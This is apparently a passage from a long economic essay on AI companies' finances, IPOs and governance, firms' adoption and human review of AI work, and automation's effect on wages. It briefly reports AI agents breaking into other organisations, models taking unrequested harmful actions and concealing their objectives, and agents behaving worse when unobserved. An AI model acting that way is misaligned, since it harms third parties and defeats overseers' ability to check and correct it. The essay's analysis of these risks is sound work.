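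Anthropic is nowhere near that point. It had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026). It then raised about $79 billion by selling shares to the public. Together, these sums are nearly three times the payments due in the coming year. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Arab48's *أنثروبيك" تسجل إيرادات بنحو 17 مليار دولار وخسائر تتجاوز 23 مليارًا* (2026). About $94 billion of the company's $104 billion net loss over those months is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to book a loss when the shares became more valuable.

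The pressure is greater on a company that has to raise more money, because new investors are paying for future growth. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its goal to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Its annualised revenue was about $12 billion short of target. Falling markets explain some of the lower valuation, but investors clearly value a company much less when its growth falls short.

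It is less clear that investors punish caution. The *Journal* attributed much of OpenAI's shortfall to the sluggish debut of GPT-6.2. OpenAI's training pauses may have contributed, but customers disliking a model doesn't show that investors dislike pauses. Amodei called for slower AI development in September and still raised a record sum in November.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, however, because the people who bought shares were funding a company that had asked for a rule for the whole industry and had not offered to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company publishes before selling shares) as a commitment to slow down only if the whole industry does. He also says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI.

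### Companies that pay their own way

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta earn large profits from other businesses, so they could delay a model without raising money. There is little sign that they are more cautious than companies that depend on investors, which suggests that this dependence is not the main cause of haste. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 while it depended on outside capital, and Meta apparently kept training in August.

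Rich companies might not be careful. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it anyway, because nobody outside the company can refuse them. Having to ask investors for money can therefore slow a company down as well as speed it up. Profitable companies have also started to borrow, so they now differ less from companies that depend on investors. Meta, for example, sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025.

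AI companies also invest in their rivals. Google and Microsoft were among the business partners lined up to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale, according to Observer. A company that owns part of a rival minds less if the rival wins. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues calls this lower enmity, and it leads to more safety in the model. But the investment also pays for computers that help the rival develop AI faster.

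### What a board can refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

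This lets directors turn down profitable work that they think is dangerous, but doesn't require them to. A court will generally accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have made it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so an outsider harmed by an AI system gets no new rights.

Who chooses the directors matters more than what duties the charter gives them. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. On most other matters, the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, and public and other shareholders hold the rest. A shareholder who wants faster releases, a dividend or a different chief executive can always be outvoted. Jarvis (2026) notes in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets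 Stage For AI IPOs* that Anthropic itself warned buyers about this.

But the trust protects safety only if the trustees want it to. Mowshowitz thinks that they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders can overrule them with the employees' support. Many employees own shares, so they have a personal reason to care about the share price. The founders may have less reason to care, because each can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock they held at the listing before losing their vote on how to use the special share, according to Mint.

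On paper, OpenAI limits investors' influence over safety decisions more strictly than Anthropic does. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and one of the foundation's committees can stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to give investors' financial interests some weight even when deciding whether a model is safe, though they may give them very little.

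A board's legal power can exceed its practical power. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. A charter cannot make employees stay or investors buy the next round of shares, and whatever the board decides, the company must still pay for computing power it has already contracted to buy.

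### Two answers to the stock market

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the most any company has raised in a listing (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price was $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed. When trading began on 19 November 2026, the shares opened at $111.50 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). They closed just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

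Anthropic had warned these buyers of 88 risks over 93 pages of its prospectus, starting with its models having taken harmful actions nobody asked for. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Its models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also got better at concealing their objectives, which may make alignment harder to measure. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might fall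 behind.

The warnings and the buyers' willingness to ignore them are limited evidence of how seriously either group took the danger. Companies list a wide range of risks because disclosure helps protect them from lawsuits if the shares fall. Some buyers may have thought the danger was tiny, while others may have thought it was real but that their own purchase wouldn't affect it.

In a September interview, Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, citing the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He later said that investors' short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety, but also that OpenAI would not stop developing frontier models and that waiting too long could do harm (Yeniçağ, 2026, *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*).

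Companies also delay going public for financial reasons. Reena Aggarwal, a finance professor at Georgetown University, blamed volatile markets and high interest rates for delays to several technology listings, according to Taube, in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*. OpenAI has faced financial pressure even while private. Its executive Greg Brockman told staff in a December memo that revenue would be the most important business metric as the company prepared to go public, probably in 2027. Mint reports that his "north star" was "time-discounted revenue", which counts a dollar this year as worth more than a dollar next year. He also told staff to resist pressures that get in the way of the mission, but a manager who follows the metric will still count each month of delay as a financial cost.

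Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from Altman. On the day of the listing, he said that the money made Anthropic stronger, that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would not give in to business pressure. He has a point, because a company with a large cash reserve and founders whom shareholders can't outvote has more freedom to wait than a private company that needs new money every year. But nobody will know how Anthropic uses that freedom until waiting puts it at a disadvantage.

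### Whether shareholders price catastrophe

Investors could in principle make developers more careful. If a company's share price fell whenever its systems did something dangerous, its managers would have a reason to prevent such behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their agents had broken into other organisations, but neither company had listed shares at the time, so those incidents don't provide a direct test.

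Investors react to AI failures, but not always in a way that encourages caution. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a factual mistake. Investors seem to have feared mainly that Google was falling behind Microsoft. A manager could have concluded either that Google should test its chatbot more or that it should move faster.

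The risk that an AI company will cause an accident that kills everyone need not lower its share price relative to other companies, even if every investor knows the odds. If an investor sees a 10 percent chance of an accident that would destroy only the company, she will pay roughly 10 percent less for its shares. But if the accident would kill everyone, her other shares, bonds and savings would be just as useless to her, so the risk gives her no reason to swap the AI company's shares for any of them.

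Fear of extinction should raise interest rates, because people who doubt that they have a future save less. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what one would expect if the releases had frightened investors. Under their model, investors either expected less economic growth after a release or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or enormous abundance, were less likely. But bond prices respond to many things, and the AI models released since are far more capable.

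Large funds have a better reason to care about disasters that people survive. Suppose a developer can earn $15 billion by releasing early, at a 1 percent risk of an accident that causes $10 trillion in harm. A fund that owns 1 percent of every listed company, including the developer, gains $150 million from the early release. If half of the harm would fall on listed companies, the fund expects to lose $500 million, so it should want the developer to wait.

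An investment fund that owns shares in Anthropic, chip makers and cloud companies could not insist that Anthropic be cautious, because the rules that stop shareholders from demanding speed also stop them from demanding caution. The fund might not want to insist anyway, since the other companies profit when AI developers hurry.

### The bubble argument

A bubble exists when people pay more for an asset than its future income can justify, usually because they hope to sell it to someone else for even more. Three facts suggest that AI is one:

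- Spending is far ahead of revenue, and OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing for now.
- The economist Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, claims that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).
- Suppliers are investing in their own customers, so some of the industry's sales may depend on its own money. The $26 billion private sale of Anthropic's shares is an example, although it is small beside what Anthropic has promised to spend.

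Investors are nervous. When the news of OpenAI's missed target came out on 4 December, shares in SoftBank, one of its main backers, fell by as much as 10 percent, according to Business Standard. Before the American market opened, Nvidia was down about 4 percent and the computing supplier CoreWeave about 7.5 percent, Realtid reports.

The case that AI investment is not a bubble rests mostly on Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, and it paid a premium for extra computing power, presumably because it could not otherwise keep up with demand. Its offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised revenue. If an established company is worth 25 times its yearly profit and keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, Anthropic would need $240 billion a year in revenue to justify that valuation, about three and a half times its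 current rate. Even if its revenue grew by only 47 percent a year, which is how much it recently grew in one quarter, it would get there in just over three years.

That doesn't seem absurd, but growth had been 144 percent in the quarter before, and both companies have been cutting prices. OpenAI's target valuation is 25 times its annualised revenue, which has been flat since September. The argument that there is a bubble is therefore more convincing for OpenAI than for Anthropic, at least based on figures from one autumn.

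### If the funding stops

A collapse in funding would slow AI development, though probably by less than the fall in share prices would suggest. Developers would order fewer chips and train fewer large models. Some suppliers borrow to build data centres that Anthropic has agreed to rent, and Arab48 reports that Anthropic warned of delays, higher prices or cancelled capacity if the lenders pull out. But existing data centres would keep running, and their owners would rent them out cheaply. Similarly, after telephone companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s and went bankrupt, other companies used the cable at bargain prices. Cheap computing power would help careless developers as much as safety researchers.

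Safety budgets would be an obvious place to save money. Customers would not notice, for instance, if OpenAI quietly dropped some of its expensive new monitoring. Companies would be more likely to keep safety work that makes a product more reliable.

A poorer developer also has less to lose. The trillion-dollar developer would accept an added chance of disaster of up to 1.5 percent to gain $15 billion from haste. If its value fell to $200 billion and the gain stayed the same, it would accept up to 7.5 percent. If the gain fell in proportion to the company's value, the limit would stay at 1.5 percent, but a company about to run out of cash would probably value quick revenue more. High share prices therefore give developers a reason to be careful, which critics of the boom tend to overlook.

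The industry would also become more concentrated, because companies with profits from other businesses could buy those without such profits. In the race models, fewer developers usually means a slower and safer race. The likely survivors include Alphabet and Meta, whose founders control most of the shareholder votes. Neither company has a trust or a foundation with the power to put safety ahead of profit.

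## How firms decide to adopt AI and how closely to supervise it

Investment in AI can pay off only if organisations buy it and use it in their work. How they use it also affects how much harm it can do. People often confuse four relevant quantities: what a model can do, how many firms use it, how much of their work it does, and how much of that work nobody checks.

Most published figures on AI adoption count users, but the risk depends mainly on how much of the AI's work goes unchecked. Suppose a law firm has a model that could draft most of its contracts. The firm counts as an AI user as soon as one partner has the model summarise her emails. Later it may let the model draft half of its contracts while a lawyer reads every line, and later still the lawyer may read only one contract in ten. By then the risk to clients has grown, even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

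### What it costs to start

A firm that wants AI to do more than summarise emails has to connect it to its own systems, check its security, retrain staff and decide who answers for mistakes. These costs are much the same for ten tasks as for a million. If a firm spends $500,000 to set up a system that saves $2 a task, it needs 250,000 tasks to break even, which favours large firms. Waiting can also save money. If the same system will cost $200,000 next year, the firm should start now only if a year's use is worth more than $300,000.

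Many firms also lack the data an AI agent needs. An agent that handles refunds, for example, needs to know which exceptions managers usually allow, and often nobody has written them down.

Larger savings require reorganising the work so that AI can do several steps in a row. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call an unbroken run of AI steps a chain, and find that chains make the gains from better AI uneven. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes five steps without a mistake only 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the firm may be able to hand over the whole chain. But those five steps may be split among three departments, which the firm would have to reorganise first. Productivity can lag behind adoption, and even fall at first, because the firm pays people to reorganise before it sees any benefit.

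Firms seem to be learning what AI is good for. TechInformed reports that adoption first fell short of firms' own expectations, then exceeded them, and roughly matched them by late 2025.

### What the surveys count

The main American source on AI adoption is a Census Bureau survey of whether firms used AI in the past two weeks. Until October 2025 the question covered only "producing goods or services", and about 10 percent of firms said yes. In November the bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The figure rose because the new wording included uses such as marketing and accounts, not because adoption surged. From December 2025 to early May 2026 it stayed between 17 and 20 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees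 Biggest AI Users* (2026).

These percentages count every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used it. Surveys of workers give higher estimates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of these workers are at firms that have not formally adopted AI and may not be supervising its use at all.

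Most firms that use AI don't use it for much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of them used it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66 percent used it only to help people with tasks.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet only 37 percent of the companies surveyed reported any effect on operating profit, roughly the same share as the year before. None of these figures measures how much of the AI's work a person checks.

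### More code than anyone can review

Software companies record their work in unusual detail, so researchers can see how much of it AI does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

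The company roughly reached its goal. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-written. But developers produced only about 12 percent more when they first used AI, and the rest came with months of practice. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output by 46 percent. They consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company bought its developers unlimited AI tools and had a lot of new code, where AI helped most.

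Pull requests measure activity, and customers pay for finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The effect shrank at each stage closer to the customer:

| Measure | Level after adopting all AI tools, compared with no AI |
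|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also found that most of the four app marketplaces they studied had more new apps than before, but total use of new apps did not increase. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

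Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. With their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, and equal weights for simplicity, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the AI-assisted input, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If X rises to 2.8, output rises by 24 percent. Even an infinite X would raise it by only 26 percent. But if the firm also found a way to double H, for instance by having AI share the reviewing, output would rise by 127 percent. A firm in this position has little to gain from faster coding and a great deal to gain from less human review.

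At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly, but this measure excludes defects that nobody has found.

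Review has also declined in open-source AI research software, though less sharply. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with signs of it. The difference disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the heaviest automators, the review rate fell from about 50 percent before coding agents arrived to below 30 percent. Their rate was already low before the agents, so AI can't explain all of their lack of review.

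### When a firm stops checking

A firm deciding whether to keep human review compares its cost with the losses it prevents. Let c be the cost of reviewing a task, d the reduction in the chance of a failure, F the cost of a failure to the firm, and E its cost to everyone else. Without review, the firm saves c but expects to lose an extra d × F. It therefore drops review when

c > d × F.

Society gains from review as long as its cost, c, is less than d × (F + E). If c is between d × F and d × (F + E), the firm drops review that it ought to keep.

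Suppose that review costs $20 a task and prevents a 0.1 percent chance of a failure that would cost the firm $5,000 and other people $30,000. Dropping review saves the firm $20 a task and adds only $5 to its own expected losses, so it drops review, even though the expected loss to everyone is $35. If the firm handles a million tasks a year, it gains $15 million, while a thousand extra failures cost other people $30 million. Liability would change the decision only if the firm expected to pay at least half of other people's losses.

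Dropping review can also be the right choice. If a better model reduced the risk that review prevents to 0.01 percent, the full expected loss would be $3.50 a task, and spending $20 to avoid it would be a waste. A firm can also concentrate review on the riskiest tasks. Suppose one task in ten accounts for 90 percent of the failures, and the firm knows which tasks these are. Reviewing one of them saves the firm an expected $45, so the firm keeps reviewing them out of self-interest. The remaining tasks each carry a full expected loss of about $4, too little to justify review.

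But firms often don't know where the failures will come from. Like customers, they may see none in the first thousand tasks and conclude that their reviewers are wasting their time. An average failure rate is also a poor guide to the risk from a flaw that could make thousands of tasks fail on the same day, or from an agent that behaves worse when it can tell that nobody is checking.

### Paying people to pay attention

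A firm that keeps human review still has to motivate its reviewers to check the AI's work carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Managers can seldom see how much effort a reviewer makes, so they reward correct results. But when the AI is almost always right, a reviewer can earn that reward almost every time by approving everything unread.

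In the $20 example, suppose that the $20 is the value of the reviewer's effort, that careful review catches every failure, and that the firm pays a bonus B for each correct result. A reviewer who skips the work loses the bonus only when the AI fails. She will do the work only if

0.001 × B ≥ 20,

so the bonus has to be at least $20,000 a task, and the firm has to pay it nearly every time. If the AI failed once in a hundred tasks, $2,000 would be enough. Even a firm that was liable for the entire harm would not pay $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $35. Fining reviewers $20,000 for each missed failure would be far cheaper for the firm, but few of them could pay, just as a developer could not pay for a $10 trillion accident.

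*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on whether results are correct, the pay needed to motivate careful review rises without limit as the AI becomes more reliable. More elaborate schemes of this kind might only slow the rise. The paper's solution is to plant errors. If the firm puts a known error into 5 percent of tasks and pays $400 for each one the reviewer corrects, careful work earns her an average of $20 a task however reliable the AI is. Airports do something similar when they project fake weapons onto baggage scans. The planted errors have to look like the AI's real ones, which is probably easier with image labels than with a large piece of software.

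Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three other options that firms may prefer: delaying adoption, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check.

Besides the problem of pay, people also relax when AI seems good. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assistant spent less time on each résumé and made worse judgments than recruiters with a lower-quality one. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study of mammogram reading in which inexperienced readers got 79.7 percent of cases right when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong.

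Reviewers can lose their skill as well. *The Institutional Window* includes a model, which it credits to Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from handling AI failures and forget when the AI does the work. To keep their skill constant, they have to work a share of cases

h = g / (f × p + g),

where p is the AI's failure rate, f is how fast people learn from failures and g is how fast they forget. If f is ten times g, people have to work half of all cases when the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and 91 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. A firm that bought AI to save labour is unlikely to do that.

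Consumers don't always want to check AI's work either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Some users had it write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, judgments or actions. But users gave above-average ratings to conversations where the risk was moderate or severe, so a developer that relies on user ratings has little reason to discourage such conversations.

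### The case that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have time to adapt to AI. A model can improve in months, but organisations and laws change over years or decades. American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because swapping a steam engine for an electric motor achieved little until owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors. They also point out that generative AI was helping with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American working hours in 2024, even though about 40 percent of adults had used it.

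"AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and customers there demand proof that it works. Failures would then appear while AI was still doing little work unsupervised, and courts, insurers and regulators could respond. Self-driving cars are an encouraging example. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

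### The case that competition speeds it up

Competition may force a firm to move sooner than it wants to. Suppose firms sell the task in the $20 example for $100, of which $10 is profit. A firm that drops review can cut its price by $12 and still earn $3 more per task than before. A competitor that matches the price but keeps its reviewers loses $2 per task. It has to drop review too, or persuade customers to pay extra for safety that most of them can't see.

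*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how competition pushes firms to automate. In the model, when AI raises output, each firm expects to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm does so. Some managers also give their staff little choice about using AI. He et al. note that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt it.

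AI companies face the fewest obstacles to adopting AI. Their staff understand the tools, most of their work is already digital, and they can use a model before anyone else can buy it. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company later estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate, so the figure deserves some caution. Help Net Security reported in September that OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

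Other companies may not be far behind, at least in software. The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software, and its share of AI-written pull requests reached about 90 percent at almost the same time. The two measures are not quite comparable, but such a lead evidently doesn't last decades.

Slow adoption by other firms also does not protect against risks that arise inside an AI company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, and no customer had deployed them.

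### What data would decide it

The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor for the economy as a whole, and their critics for software. The most useful missing statistic is the share of consequential actions that AI takes without a person checking, by industry and over time. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, this share should stay low in dangerous work until AI has built up a long record of reliability, however capable the models become. If competition matters more, the share should rise soon after the first firm in an industry drops human review, and rise fastest in industries with thin profits and many rivals. It would also help to know whether firms that keep human review lose customers, and whether firms that dropped it restore it after a serious failure.

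Counting reviews would not show how carefully people check the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment, and the records don't show how many of those reviewers had read the code. Firms could find out by planting errors and publishing how many their reviewers catch. This test would be especially valuable inside AI companies, and the outside evaluators due to examine OpenAI's models could ask to run it there.

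## When AI replaces labour and what happens to wages

A firm that lets AI handle a task without a person checking it no longer has to pay for that person's time. Whether the person ends up poorer depends on what other work is available and what it pays. There may be plenty of other work as long as people can still do some tasks better than AI. The effect on wages is much less clear if AI can do every task.

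### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually study automation with a task model developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also cuts costs, so firms can lower prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks machines can't do. Over time, new tasks also appear in which people have the advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

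Suppose a contract takes a law firm ten hours, six for drafting and four for advising the client. The firm sells 100 contracts a month, so it needs 1,000 hours of work. AI then takes over the drafting at almost no cost, and the firm lowers its price. Each contract now takes four hours of a lawyer's time, so the firm needs 600 hours if it sells 150 contracts and 1,200 if it sells 300. AI is a substitute for labour when more AI lowers the value of a person's work, and a complement when it raises that value. Here AI is a substitute for the firm's lawyers as a group if sales stay below 250 contracts a month, and a complement if they rise above that. But a junior lawyer who only drafts loses her work either way, unless she can learn to advise.

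New tasks have been a major source of jobs in the past. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But new work can take decades to appear. Titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of work in 1990, and those added during the 1990s for 11.4 percent in 2000, more than twenty years after the first mass-market personal computers. A different method gives 8.2 percent for 1990 and 4.4 percent for 2000, so it isn't certain that the share rose.

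Job losses tend to come before new jobs because an established company can use AI to answer its customers' questions straight away, while a new company that uses AI to write software still has to find customers before it hires many people. The speed of automation can matter as much as its extent. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

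### If AI can do every task

The reinstatement effect depends on people being better than machines at some of the new tasks. If AI can do a new task from the start, the task creates no demand for labour.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI can do increasingly complex ones. Wages then depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there is no limit, and enough of the work is very complex, people always have some tasks left and wages may rise forever. For example, suppose each doubling of AI's ability automates a tenth of the tasks that people still do. About half of today's tasks would remain after six doublings, and some would remain after a hundred. If there is a limit, AI eventually passes it and wages collapse.

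Wages can also fall well before that. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, where they need buildings, tools and other capital to be productive. If automation outpaces investment in this capital, there are too many workers for the capital available, and wages fall.

Nobody knows whether the complexity of the tasks people can do has a limit. A task may look endlessly complex only because no machine has done it yet, and since human brains are limited, it would be surprising if there were no limit. The main scenario in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises Korinek and Suh's work, assumes a limit and reaches full automation within 20 years. The 20-year figure is an input based on one researcher's view of when AGI might arrive, so the model provides no evidence for it.

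### The cost of replacing a person with computers

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all useful work, including physical work through machines, if it has enough computing power. An employer will then pay a person no more than it would cost to have computers do the same work:

W ≤ P × C,

where W is the hourly wage, P is the price of using one chip for an hour, and C is the number of chips needed to match the person.

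Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and ten chips can do an accountant's work. The accountant can then earn at most $20 an hour. If better software does the job with one chip, that limit falls to $2. If demand for computing power doubles the rent instead, the limit rises to $40, so scarce computing power protects wages.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ and AI needs as much computing power as a brain, the cap on the accountant's wage would be between $20 and $2,000 an hour. But AI may need far less computing power than a brain. A pocket calculator, for example, has a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power but does arithmetic faster than a person.

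In the long run, wages in this model stay above zero but stop growing, while output keeps growing with computing power. If total wages settled at $15 trillion a year and output grew from $30 trillion to $300 trillion, labour's share would fall from 50 to 5 percent and keep falling as output grew. Most income would go to the owners of computers. People could still be well off if they owned some of the computers or received part of the income from them.

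Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. The argument holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Suppose a farmer grows $100 of food a day on land that costs $20 to rent, which leaves her $80. If an automated farm or a data centre would pay $90 for the land, she has to match that rent and is left with $10. She can no longer afford to farm the old way, even though she can still grow as much food as before.

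Restrepo acknowledges this problem, but replies that AI would probably make land and energy more plentiful, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and rents would rise. That would help a farmer who owns her land, but not one who rents it.

Wages could also adjust smoothly or in jumps. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way, although pay in a particular occupation can fall for a while. If the obstacle is software, firms may automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Suppose an engineer earns $200 an hour because nobody else can do her job, and then new software can do it for $20 an hour. Her wage drops to $20 at once if she has no other task to move to.

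### Whether comparative advantage guarantees paid work

A common reply is that people will always have paid work because of comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version in which people might find it worth trading with ants, however small and weak, because doing the ants' work themselves would take time away from something better.

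The argument from comparative advantage is valid but limited. Suppose a group of computers can spend an hour either doing research worth $100 or writing 50 routine letters. Each letter costs the computers' owner $2 in lost research. A person who writes one letter an hour is worth hiring at any wage below $2 an hour, even though the computers are 50 times faster.

But the argument doesn't show that the person can live on $2 an hour. If food and shelter cost $40 a day, she would have to work 20 hours a day. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

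The wage also depends on computing power staying scarce. If there are so many computers that another hour of research is worth only $20, a letter costs 40 cents and the person earns 40 cents an hour. In Restrepo's model, this decline eventually stops because extra computing power can always expand production across the whole economy, but the wage does not necessarily settle at a level that supports a person.

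A worthwhile trade may still not happen, because hiring someone has costs beyond wages. If it costs $3 an hour to give her instructions, check her letters and wait for her to finish, the owner won't hire her even if she works for free.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people will keep any essential job either. Restrepo points out that if only people did some task that growth depends on, such as producing energy, their fixed number would hold back the whole economy. Its owners would therefore use computers for that task too, even if comparative advantage seems to favour leaving it to people. People might be left with only the work that growth doesn't depend on.

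### Work that buyers want a person to do

Some customers care about who does the work as well as how good it is. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but people still watch human champions. Restrepo suggests that people could keep doing the work in hospitality, live performance and entertainment for similar reasons.

But he doubts that this preference is unlimited. Someone who prefers a human therapist to an equally good AI one might change her mind if the AI had the skills of a whole team of experts, was available at any hour and never got tired. In his model, a human touch takes a lot of computing power to make up for, so it raises the cap on the wage but does not remove it.

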